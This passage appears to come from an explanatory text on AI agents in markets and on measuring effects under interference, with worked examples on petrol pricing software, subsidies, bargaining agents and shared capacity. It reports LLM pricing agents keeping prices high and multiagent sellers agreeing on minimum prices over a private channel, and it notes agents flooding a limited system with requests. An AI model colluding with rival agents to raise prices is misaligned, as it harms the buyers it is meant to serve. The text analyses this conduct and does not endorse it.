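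In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profitability. The average price was $1.79, and profits were a little less than halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. GPT-5.2 competed more than GPT-4 had under the same instructions, but prices were still well above the competitive level.

An agent's effect also depends on its rival's instructions. When Fish and colleagues gave the two firms' agents different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. But the agent reminded about lower prices charged less than the other and earned more.

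Bichler and colleagues found that the technical set-up also affects prices. Agents that chose a new price every round using a full record of both sellers' prices could keep prices high, even though the cheaper seller took every customer. Other agents saw a summary of their own profits and chose, every 25 rounds, the probabilities of charging different prices. When these agents faced each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. An authority that examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

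Besides keeping prices high, agents can avoid competing by dividing up the market, as agents that chose quantities did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Groups of more than two agents can also collude. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods that each had bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

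In other runs, Anthropic removed every direct means of communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed what each seller charged. Anthropic calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it. Sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely, though that price would be close to the wholesale cost. Anthropic doesn't report how far the agents' prices were above cost. The agents may also have matched partly because they were alike, since agents in Anthropic's other experiments often made the same choice.

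### How closely the experiments resemble real markets

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many complications. Its main version has two firms, constant demand and no new entrants, whereas a real seller that charges too much may attract competitors. People may also intervene, as in the commercial systems Bichler and colleagues mention, where an agent prepares a price change for a person to approve. But real agents may find ways to communicate that the researchers deliberately removed.

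The petrol market is unusually similar to the experiments, because neighbouring stations sell nearly the same product and can see each other's prices immediately. The petrol data and the experiments are both weaker guides to markets with many sellers or secret prices. Assad and colleagues could not observe whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If the stations did, a shared program may have coordinated their prices, which would be a different problem from two separate programs learning to avoid a price war.

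The experiments with language models do not show what a lone agent would do among human sellers. Fish and colleagues compared the prices set by pairs of agents with a calculated competitive price, not with prices set by people. The German study, by contrast, compared markets where none, some or all of the sellers used software.

### A trial with few adopters

Suppose a software company gives its program to randomly chosen stations. Margins rise by 40% in markets where every station has the program and don't change anywhere else. If 5% of stations get it, a treated station in a two-station market has a treated rival 5% of the time, so its average gain is 0.05 × 40%, or 2%. In a three-station market, both rivals have the program only 0.25% of the time, so the average gain is 0.1%. Untreated stations never gain, so these averages are also the differences the trial would measure between treated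 and untreated stations.

| Share of stations with the program | Gap in two-station markets | Gap in three-station markets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 36% | 32% |

The global effect is 40% in both kinds of market, so even a trial with half the stations would miss at least half of it.

The company could measure the full effect by giving the program to every station in some markets and to none in others, as Airbnb did with clusters of listings. The test would have to run for a long time, since margins in Germany took about a year to rise. A switchback test that turned the program on and off every week would probably miss the effect. The company would also have to count the cost to drivers.

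The petrol stations gained from pricing software only once all their rivals had adopted it, whereas the job applicants' gain disappeared once everyone had an agent. Interference can therefore make an effect grow or shrink as adoption spreads, so a small pilot that finds no effect is weak evidence that a general release would have none.

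## A simulated market in which the true effects are known

Researchers can run the same simulated market with the treatment everywhere and again with it nowhere, which they can't do with a real market. This lets them check an estimate of the global effect against the true effect. Demiroglu built a simulated market in which some firms receive a subsidy, and used it to find out which effects a researcher's usual methods recover.

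### Four firms and a subsidy

In the smallest version, four firms sell the same product. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus the total quantity. Economists call this Cournot competition. A unit costs between 17 and 23 to make, and the subsidy pays a treated firm 5 per unit. Treated firms therefore produce more, which lowers the price for all four.

To simplify, suppose every firm has a cost of exactly 20 and chooses the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others produce.

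| Subsidised firms | Price | Profit with the subsidy | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | – | 256 |
| 1 | 35 | 400 | 225 |
| 2 | 34 | 361 | 196 |
| 3 | 33 | 324 | 169 |
| 4 | 32 | 289 | – |

A firm gains 144 if it alone receives the subsidy, but only 33 if all four firms receive it, because the price then falls by 4 and customers get most of the benefit.

The simulated firms learn by Q-learning instead of making this calculation. The pricing programs in the 2020 experiment also used Q-learning, but these firms have no memory of what their rivals did. Each firm tries 21 possible quantities over 20,000 periods. The subsidy starts after 2,500 periods, and the outcome is a firm's average profit over the last 500. With four firms, profits end up 22% above the competitive level. The extra profit can't come from firms punishing one another, since they have no memory, and Demiroglu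 doesn't explain it.

### The same market in four versions

When the subsidy starts, the simulation splits each market into four copies. No firms are subsidised in the first copy, half are in the second, and all are in the third. The fourth is the same as the second, except that one randomly chosen firm has its subsidy added or removed. All four copies use the same random draws, so they differ only because of which firms are subsidised. The true effects are averages over 15,000 markets.

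| Effect on a firm's profit | Simplified calculation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 132 | 124.6 |
| Total effect on the treated | 105 | 101.5 |
| Spillover on the untreated | −60 | −50.0 |
| Global effect | 33 | 45.6 |
| Treated–untreated gap | 165 | 151.5 |

The gap is 101.5 − (−50.0) = 151.5, more than three times the global effect. A third of the gap comes from harm to the firms without a subsidy.

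The gap is also 22% larger than the direct effect, probably because a treated firm faces one fewer treated rival than an untreated firm does, as in the example of the job applicants. Demiroglu suggests this explanation but did not test it. The simplified calculation supports it, since the gap there is 361 − 196 = 165, while two firms that each have one subsidised rival differ by 361 − 225 = 136.

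With eight firms, the gap is only 13% larger than the direct effect but more than five times the global effect (99.5 against 19.2). A larger market therefore makes the ordinary comparison a better guide for one firm considering the subsidy, but a worse one for a government considering it for all firms.

### Why better statistics did not help

Demiroglu then applied several standard methods to the data a real researcher would have, which cover only one version of each market. The simplest method subtracts the average profit of untreated firms from that of treated firms. Another makes this comparison within each market, and a third is difference-in-differences. The two most sophisticated use machine learning. *Double machine learning* predicts each firm's profit and its chance of treatment from its cost and earlier profit, then estimates how the unpredicted parts of profit and treatment are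 related. A *causal forest* uses many decision trees to find similar firms, then compares the treated ones with the untreated ones.

When a random half of the firms in every market received the subsidy, all five methods estimated the gap between treated and untreated firms to within 1%. A researcher who used those estimates as the global effect would have been off by between 230% and 430%.

The simplified calculation shows why machine learning could not do better. If two of the four firms in every market are subsidised, the data contain profits of 361 and 196. The global effect is the difference between 289 and 256, and neither number is in the data. Machine learning can correct for differences between treated and untreated firms, but random assignment had already dealt with those.

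### Summarising the treatment of others

To estimate the global effect, a method has to account for how many of a firm's rivals are treated. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, use the term *exposure mapping* for a rule that turns the full list of who was treated, along with facts about one participant, into that participant's exposure. In their experiment on a programme against conflict in schools, a student could be exposed by taking part or by having friends who took part. In the simulated market, a firm's exposure is whether it is subsidised and what share of its rivals are.

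The mapping replaces the enormous number of potential outcomes with a few, but two conditions must hold. First, the mapping must be complete, meaning that any two assignments that give a participant the same exposure give that participant the same outcome. Second, every participant must have some chance of receiving each exposure the researcher wants to compare.

The second condition fails when half the firms in every market are subsidised. A subsidised firm then always has one subsidised rival and an unsubsidised firm always has two, so the data can't separate the effect of a firm's own subsidy from that of its rivals' subsidies.

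An experiment can recover the global effect by varying the share of subsidised firms across markets. Suppose equal numbers of the markets in the first table have one, two and three subsidised firms. A straight-line fit to their profits gives a gain of 132 from a firm's own subsidy and a loss of 33 for each subsidised rival. A firm in a fully subsidised market has three such rivals, so the fit predicts a gain of 132 − 3 × 33 = 33. This is exactly the global effect, although the data include no market where all or none of the firms are subsidised.

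Demiroglu did the same in the simulation by subsidising 25%, 50% or 75% of firms, depending on the market, and adding the share of treated rivals to the estimators. The table shows the error in the estimated global effect. The last two columns cover markets where a firm's cost and earlier profit influenced whether it got the subsidy.

| Firms per market | Machine learning, random subsidy | Straight line, random subsidy | Machine learning, selected firms | Straight line, selected firms |
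|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | −3% | −4% | −6% |
| 6 | −2% | −16% | −16% | −21% |
| 8 | +9% | −15% | −24% | −36% |

The machine-learning figures are for double machine learning, and the causal forest's figures were always within two points of them. Machine learning improved on the straight line in the larger markets, but only after the design had provided the variation it needed.

The evidence for these estimators is weaker than it looks in the random-subsidy columns. Across both machine-learning methods, 8 of the 12 results were within 10% of the true value, too few to pass the test Demiroglu had set in advance. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true global effect in only 82% to 94% of runs.

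### Where the estimates fail

Selection is the clearest problem. Under selection, even the simple gap overstates the direct effect by 70% to 85% when every market has the same treated share. Difference-in-differences estimates looked accurate under selection, but they also showed an effect in almost every run in which Demiroglu had switched the subsidy off. This may be because some selected firms had been lucky earlier and then fell back.

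The estimates were also poor in markets of 12 firms. With random subsidies, they were at least 23% too small. With selection, double machine learning estimated a global effect of −6.5 when the true effect was 11.2, which would make a helpful subsidy look harmful. However, only about half of these markets had settled by the end, so the errors could come from the number of firms or from their unfinished learning. Demiroglu doesn't count these runs as evidence against the method.

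How fast the firms learn can also change the true effects. In a trial run with six firms, a slow learning rate gave a spillover of −2.7 and a global effect of 50.7. At the rate Demiroglu chose for the main study, the figures were −44.7 and 27.5. The slow learners presumably kept the subsidy without producing much more, so the price hardly moved. A researcher who measured a real market before its firms had adjusted would see a similarly small spillover.

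All the estimates also extrapolate from shares between 25% and 75% to shares of zero and 100%. This worked for the subsidy because each additional treated rival does about the same damage. It would have failed in German petrol markets with three stations, where a line drawn through the markets with one or two adopters would have predicted no effect when all three adopted. Including some markets at 0% and 100%, as in the French study, avoids the extrapolation.

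Another danger is that an exposure mapping may leave something out. The share of rivals who are treated, for example, counts all rivals equally, although some may matter more than others. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) points out that researchers usually use the same mapping both to define the effect they want to measure and to state an assumption about how interference works. The definition can be useful even if the assumption is false. For instance, the average effect of having half of one's rivals treated instead of a quarter is meaningful even if it matters which rivals they are. The estimates remain sound if whatever the mapping omits is only weakly related from one participant to the next, but researchers generally cannot test this.

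When that condition fails, an estimate can have the wrong sign, Demiroglu notes, citing work by the economist Michael Leung. Suppose a friend's job-search agent helps people by telling them about vacancies, but people whose friends have agents mostly live in towns full of agents, where competition is fiercer. If the mapping records only whether friends have agents, a friend's agent would look harmful.

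### Small random price changes

Varying the treated share requires many separate markets, and a platform may have only one. Munro and colleagues found a way to estimate spillovers within a single market if it has many buyers and sellers who affect one another only through prices. The platform assigns the treatment at random and also makes tiny random changes to the price each person faces, for instance through its fees. Half the people pay or receive slightly more and half slightly less, so the market price stays about the same.

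The example is a simulated market for freelance work. Freelancers' costs and customers' valuations are spread evenly between 1 and 2, which can be read as $100 and $200. A freelancer whose cost is below the price does one job, and does a second job 30% of the time. A reminder from the platform raises the chance of a second job to 70%. The platform wants to know how freelancers' revenue would change if it reminded everyone.

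With equal numbers of freelancers and customers and a random half of freelancers reminded, the price is $140. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. The trial shows that a reminder leads the average freelancer to do 0.16 more jobs, worth $22.40. This is the direct effect.
2. The random price changes show that a $1 rise reduces demand by 0.01 jobs per customer and increases supply by 0.015 jobs per freelancer. The price must therefore fall by 0.16/0.025 = $6.40 to absorb the extra work.
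3. They also show that each $1 fall costs the average freelancer $2.70, so the fall of $6.40 costs $17.28.
4. The net gain is 22.40 − 17.28, or about $5.

The true global effect is also about $5, so an ordinary trial would have overstated the benefit by a factor of more than four. Strictly speaking, the method estimates the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment. That is close to the global effect here because supply and demand respond at a fairly constant rate over the range.

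The price changes must be small enough not to disturb the market, which makes their effects hard to measure. If the size of the changes is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of participants, making the market 64 times as large reduces the margin of error to an eighth for the direct effect but only to a half for the indirect effect.

The published version uses an example based on cash transfers to poor families in remote villages in the Philippines. The transfers increased demand for eggs, and egg prices were about 3% higher in villages that received the money. Munro, Kuang and Wager estimate in their *Supplemental Appendix for Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* that the transfer would have improved eligible children's height for their age by about 0.45 standard deviations at the old price. The higher price reduced this gain to 0.32 and lowered the other village children's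 height for their age by about 0.13. A Center for Global Development article links the price increases to a 34% rise in stunting among children outside the programme in areas where most families received money.

The method needs participants too small to move the price. A freelancer who does one job more or less can take the price as given, so the platform can measure how supply responds to it. But each of Demiroglu's four firms moves the price for all of them and decides how much to produce partly by how its rivals behave, so there is no fixed relation between price and supply that small price changes could reveal. Munro and colleagues say that markets with powerful firms would probably need other techniques, and Demiroglu leaves open whether a version of their method could work.

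The theory also assumes that participants respond to prices independently of one another. Thousands of instances of one AI agent might violate this assumption, even if each spends very little, because they could all respond to a price in the same way.

### A real market with large traders

When participants are large enough to move prices, a researcher can use a model of competition instead. In *Using Individual-Level Randomized Treatment to Learn about Market Structure*, Casaburi and Reed (2022) paid a bonus to randomly chosen traders who buy cocoa from farmers in Sierra Leone. These traders, about a fifth of the total, bought more than four times as much cocoa as the others but paid farmers a similar price. The similar prices suggested that farmers saw the traders as nearly interchangeable.

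Casaburi and Reed put these differences into a Cournot model of competition between buyers. The model implied that the bonus raised treated traders' purchases by 174% and lowered other traders' purchases by 38%. About 90% of the treated traders' gain was therefore cocoa that their rivals would otherwise have bought, and the rest was additional cocoa.

They also used changes in the world price, which affect all traders at once, to estimate that about 12 traders competed for each farmer's cocoa, about 50% more than they counted in a typical village. If an experiment had assigned the bonus by village, traders with the bonus would therefore still have competed against traders without it. Their results depend on the Cournot model being right. Researchers who randomise whole markets don't need such a model, but they do have to know where one market ends.

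### Small reforms when the rules are known

Some markets, such as auctions and school admissions systems, have an explicit rule for deciding who gets what. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (Arkhangelsky and Rutgers, 2025) shows that a researcher who knows the rule can work out the effect of a small reform from one market, without changing prices or varying the treated share.

Suppose a training course has a fixed number of places and admits the applicants with the highest scores. A random group of applicants uses an AI agent that improves their scores. These users are 10 percentage points more likely than other applicants to get a place, and they later earn €400 a year more on average. But each extra place they get displaces someone at the admission cutoff. If a place is worth €3,000 a year to that person, a researcher can account for the displacement by subtracting €3,000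 from the earnings of everyone admitted. The difference between users and non-users is then 400 − 0.10 × 3,000 = €100. Giving the agent to a few more applicants therefore raises total earnings by €100 a year per additional user, not €400.

The researcher can estimate the €3,000 by comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, as economists already do to measure the benefits of schools. The calculation requires complete data on applications, and it assumes that applicants cannot gain by changing what they submit in response to their rivals' behaviour.

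This calculation works only for small reforms. If many more applicants used the agent, the cutoff would rise well above its present level and exclude people who now get in comfortably. All of those people currently have places, so the data don't show what they would earn without one. Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, estimates the effects of larger changes in some auctions and matching systems by rerunning the market's rule on reweighted data, but Arkhangelsky and Rutgers caution that methods for estimating global effects often rely on strong assumptions. A course that introduced the agent gradually could repeat the calculation at each step, though each result would cover only the next small increase.

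## Bargaining agents in Anthropic's office marketplace

When AI agents bargain with each other, a better agent can help its user by getting a better price, which costs the other side the same amount, or by completing a worthwhile trade that a weaker agent would have missed. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents traded real belongings. The stronger agents got better prices and made more deals, but the experiment can't show how much a market gains when everyone's agent improves.

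### Four copies of one market

In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people handed over the goods sold in its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real only after filling in a survey about all four.

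The treatment is having Opus instead of Haiku, and each mixed market is an ordinary trial in which about half the people are treated. Many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results under both models. The intervals in the table are calculated from the p-values Anthropic reports.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
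|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.1 more | 0.8 to 3.3 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.2 lower to 13.5 higher |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | $0.26 to $5.10 higher |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | $0.48 to $4.42 lower |

The median price was $12, so each price effect is about a fifth of a typical sale. Both estimates compare prices for the same item in different markets. But the agents chose which deals to make, and Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, which would make the effects look too large.

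Users didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets and ranked the results, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Statistical significance would have required at least 20 to prefer Opus, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. Still, a company that judged its agents by customer satisfaction would have had little reason to think Haiku users were getting worse deals.

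### A better price for one side

In one mixed market, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65. In the other, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Suppose the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. The sale then creates $50 of value at any price in between. At $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $42. At $65, the seller gains $35 and the buyer gains $15, so the better agent moved $27 from one colleague to the other without changing the total.

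Opus can't give everyone this advantage. To simplify the estimates, suppose an Opus agent gets $2.50 more when it sells and pays $2.50 less when it buys, whoever is on the other side. The table shows what someone who sells one item and buys another gains or loses compared with a market where everyone has Haiku.

| Share of people with Opus | With Opus | With Haiku | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | +$5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
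| Half | +$2.50 | −$2.50 | $5.00 |
| Almost everyone | $0 | −$5.00 | $5.00 |

A trial would find the same $5 advantage whether it gave Opus to a few people or to most of them. But the average gain across all participants is always zero, because every dollar one person receives comes from another. As with the job applicants, each person still has a reason to pay up to $5 for the better agent.

The actual prices were less symmetrical. In a summary of Anthropic's technical appendix, the blogger dgallitelli gives the average price for each pairing in the mixed markets.

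| | Opus buyer | Haiku buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Opus seller | $18.63 (115 deals) | $24.18 (93 deals) |
| Haiku seller | $18.84 (104 deals) | $19.69 (52 deals) |

Only the price that Opus sellers got from Haiku buyers stands out. Opus may have been especially good at getting a weaker buyer to pay more, but these averages cover different goods, so Opus sellers may instead have sold Haiku buyers more expensive things. If Haiku buyers really do badly only against Opus sellers, their disadvantage would grow as more sellers switched to Opus, rather than staying constant as it does in the simplified version.

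### Were the extra deals new?

The two extra deals per person could be a net gain, since a voluntary trade normally benefits both sides. But an Opus agent might have bought a lamp that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, which would leave the total number of trades unchanged, like the number of jobs in the example of the 100 applicants.

If the extra deals Opus agents made took none away from other agents, moving all 69 people from Haiku to Opus would add about 71 deals to the market (69 × 2.07 ÷ 2, because each deal involves two people). If every extra deal replaced one that other agents would have made, the move would add none. The increase could also exceed 71, because an Opus agent that proposes more trades creates opportunities for the agents it trades with, including those running on Haiku.

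The number of deals in each kind of market gives a rough indication of displacement. The two mixed markets had 364 deals, an average of 182. All four markets had 782, which leaves 418 for the two all-Opus markets, an average of 209. The all-Opus markets therefore averaged 27 more deals than the markets where only half the participants had Opus. With no displacement, we would expect about 36 more. This is only weak evidence that displacement was small, because the 27 could easily be luck. The two all-Opus markets used identical models and still differed by 46 deals, with 186 in one and 232 in the other.

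More deals don't always mean more value, either. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

### The market that Project Deal left out

The global effect of moving everyone from Haiku to Opus is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). Project Deal observed Y(1, 1) twice but never Y(0, 0), because no market used Haiku alone. Observing Y(0, 0) would require a run with the same 69 interviews and goods, and with every agent on Haiku.

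The best outcome to compare would be the total value created, summing over all deals the most the buyer would pay minus the least the seller would accept. Both figures could come from the interviews, and the agreed price doesn't affect the total. Participants could also rank what they got in the all-Haiku and all-Opus markets, so that an unwanted snowboard would count as a loss.

One all-Haiku run would not be enough. If the difference of 46 deals between the two all-Opus markets is typical, comparing two markets of each kind would give a margin of error of about 64 deals, nearly as large as the whole effect would be without displacement. With 20 markets of each kind, the margin would be about 20 deals. Extra runs with a quarter or three quarters of people on Opus would show how the effect changes with the treated share, as in the French study.

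Researchers can rerun a market of software agents as often as they can Demiroglu's simulated firms, and the agents in Anthropic's marketplace trade real people's goods. But the reruns leave out how people would respond, for instance by listing more of their belongings after hearing that agents get good prices.

In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each offered a book, and their agents traded the books with one another. The researchers re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did. In Project Deal, too, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had made no statistically significant difference once the researchers allowed for higher asking prices.

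Participants in the sequel also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check what the agents knew about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent put two books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concludes that the markets fell short mostly because the agents lacked this information, and less because of how they traded. When missing information is the main limit, a better negotiator can change who gets the most popular books but can do little for the group as a whole.

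凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that some cooperative agents accepted less-wanted books so that everyone would get one, while agents told to be ruthless did slightly better for their owners.

### The advantage of replying first

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of relative advantage in a simulated market. Some agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, while others represented the businesses. A customer might ask for a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice its usual price to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing. On a $20 order, the customer gains $20 if everything fits and loses $20 if there is no outdoor seating.

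This measure mixes the two kinds of gain. Finding a restaurant that fits creates value, whereas a discount only moves money from the restaurant to the customer. The agents were good at finding a fit when the researchers gave them the three best matches, and two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to the best possible result. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

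Part of the reason may be that the agents tended to take the first offer. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

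Even this smallest advantage would make a seller's fast agent look very good in a trial. Suppose three equally good contractors compete for each job, and the first offer wins 60% of the time, the second 27% and the third 13%. If all three are equally slow, chance decides the order and each wins a third of the jobs. If one contractor gets an agent that replies instantly, that contractor wins 60% and the other two win 20% each. Once all three have such agents, each wins a third again, but a contractor who gave up the agent would win only 13%.

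When every seller is fast, customers still get answers sooner and contractors still pay for the software. Which offer arrives first may then depend on a few milliseconds' difference between servers. As long as buyers' agents take the first acceptable offer, a contractor gains little by charging less or doing better work. Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race that favors speed over quality, though they did not observe one, because neither the agents nor the market in their simulation adapted to earlier results.

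High-frequency traders have already had such an arms race on stock exchanges. One response is the frequent batch auction, which collects orders over a short interval and handles them together, so that arriving slightly earlier makes no difference. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, lists slower price discovery as the drawback. A shopping agent could get much the same benefit by waiting a minute and comparing every offer. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may already be more patient. If so, a fast seller's agent would lose its advantage even though it had not changed.

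### When sellers reprice for AI shoppers

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI agents that compare every product can raise prices. In the model, three firms sell products of high, middle and low quality. A shopping site lists two of them, and people shopping without AI compare only those two. They also give too much weight to either price or quality, whichever differs more in percentage terms. In equilibrium this is price, so sellers have to keep prices low. An AI agent considers all three products and gives quality its full weight, which lets the maker of the best product charge more.

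Suppose the keenest shopper values the three products at $200, $150 and $100, and other shoppers value them proportionally less, spread evenly down to zero. Shoppers who choose for themselves give quality half its proper weight. The formulas in the model then give these results:

| | No AI, site lists A and B | No AI, site lists A and C | An agent for every shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A | $15.38 | $28.57 | $28.95 |
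| Price of B | $5.77 | – | $7.89 |
| Price of C | – | $7.14 | $2.63 |
| Average shopper's gain (value minus price) | $84.62 | $71.43 | $75.80 |

If the site lists A and B, a single shopper who gets an agent gains about $1 on average by avoiding mistakes (the direct effect), even if the agent never finds C. One shopper's agent doesn't change prices. But when every shopper has an agent, the price of A nearly doubles and the average shopper ends up about $9 worse off than without AI (the global effect).

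If the site had listed A and C instead, the same agents would leave the average shopper about $4 better off. Prices with agents are the same in both cases, because the agents look beyond the site, so only the prices before the agents arrived differ. Those were already low when the site listed A and B, because the two are close substitutes.

Guo and colleagues also model an AI assistant that recommends the two best products and leaves the choice to the shopper. The assistant can leave a shopper worse off even if the product they used to buy becomes cheaper. Suppose a shopper values A at $100, B at $80 and C at $50, but gives differences in quality only half weight when comparing products. At first, the shopper chooses between A at $24 and C at $4. A's extra quality seems worth $25 and costs $20 more, so they buy A and gain $76. The assistant then recommends A, now $20, and B at $8. A's extra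 quality over B seems worth only $10 and costs $12 more, so the shopper buys B and gains $72, which is $4 less than before, even though the assistant correctly ranked A first.

The model assumes that the AI has exact information about how much each shopper will pay for quality, which the agents that traded books did not have. It also compares a market where everyone uses AI with one where nobody does, so it doesn't show how prices would change as adoption spread.

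An ordinary trial could not detect the harm from the agents. If a site gave agents to a random half of its shoppers, sellers would still charge both halves the same prices. At any given prices, an agent that picks the best product can only help its user, so shoppers with agents would do at least as well as those without, even if the agents had raised prices for both groups. To measure the global effect, the site would have to assign agents by whole product category instead of by shopper, and wait for sellers to change their prices.

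## Identical agents and a resource with limited capacity

Agents can get in each other's way by doing the same thing at the same time. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

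Requesting a resource often probably makes sense for a single agent, because it can get access before slower rivals. When every agent does this, none gains an advantage and the system has to handle millions of requests.

The agents also behaved alike in other experiments. When 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same moment, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". When agents that could talk to one another each had to create something impressive, more than half still wrote either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

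### How similar choices cause overload

Suppose N agents each decide whether to use a resource, and each does so with probability p. Count a decision to use it as 1 and a decision not to as 0. One agent's choice then has a variance of p(1 − p). If the choices are independent, the variance of the total is N times that. If any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a further ρp(1 − p). The variance of the total is therefore

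Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the same factor that widened the margin of error when Airbnb assigned whole clusters of listings.

Suppose 1,000 agents each use a server half the time, and the server can handle 550 requests at once. Average demand is 500 requests in every row of the table.

| Correlation between any two agents | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of more than 550 requests | Capacity that keeps the chance of overload at 0.1% |
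|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.1% | 549 |
| 0.01 | 52 | 17% | 662 |
| 0.1 | 159 | 38% | 991 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the operator needs room for almost every agent at once. Adding users doesn't smooth out the peaks. With a million agents and room for 550,000, independent agents would practically never overload the server, but at a correlation of 0.1 the chance of an overload is 38%. The same arithmetic applies to trading programs that sell at the same time.

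These figures assume that the total follows a normal distribution, which is accurate for independent choices but may not be for correlated ones. A correlation of 0.1 could also arise if the agents chose independently in 90% of rounds and all made the same choice in the other 10%. The resource would then be overloaded in only about 5% of rounds, but in nearly all of those rounds all 1,000 agents would arrive.

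### Agents that share an identifier

The correlation between real agents can be far higher than 0.1. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, measured it in groups of four agents that could not communicate. Each agent decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group's loss was the squared difference between the share that took part and one third.

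Each agent also saw an identifier, a long random number like those software assigns to users and records. When each agent had its own identifier, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as agents choosing independently with a probability of one third. When all four agents had the same identifier, the average participation rate stayed about the same, but all four made the same choice in around 90% of groups. The loss was 3.5 to 3.8 times what independent choices would have produced. For four agents, the bracketed term in the formula is 1 + 3ρ, so the correlation was about 0.8 to 0.9.

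The agents tended to take part if the identifier was in the lowest third of its possible range. This is a reasonable way for one agent to act a third of the time, and testing one agent with many identifiers would reveal no problem. But agents working on the same record may all see the same identifier.

Some common identifiers begin with the time they were created. When the four agents had different identifiers created in the same millisecond, the leading digits put all of them in the lowest third, and more than 90% of the agents took part. This changed the average participation rather than its spread, and an engineer who corrected the average would still have to check whether the agents chose independently.

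### When diversity and learning help

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that a mixture of models that learn from experience causes less overload than identical ones only at some levels of scarcity. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that had room for between one and six of them. Each agent ran on a small language model, such as GPT-2, that read how many agents had used the resource in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Some agents tended to follow the prediction, using the resource when it implied there would be room, and others tended to do the opposite.

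Johnson compared five versions, starting with agents that tossed independent coins. The others added learning, different models, both, and finally a tendency to form groups with similar agents. When the resource had room for less than about half of the agents, the coin-tossers overloaded it least, and identical models that learned did worst. When it had room for more than about 60%, the mixed models that learned almost never overloaded it. The switch came at about the same ratio of capacity to agents with 11 agents as with 15.

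Johnson's explanation is that the seven agents split into blocks that act together, typically of three, three and one. A block of three overloads a resource with room for two but fits into one with room for four. Demand still varies less than it would if all seven agents moved together, because its variance is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared block sizes, which is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for these blocks and 7² = 49 for a single block of seven. With 15 agents, forming groups lowered the rate of overload by about 12 percentage points when there was room for 40% of them, and raised it by about 9 points when there was room for 67%.

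Johnson recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations give every car the same cheap software. But the simplest agents in the comparison did well because each decided whether to go by an independent coin toss, with the probability set to capacity divided by the number of agents. Copies of one model that read the same data may not be independent, as the shared identifiers show. Even independent tosses don't work very well, because when seven cars each go with a probability of two sevenths, more than two arrive 32% of the time.

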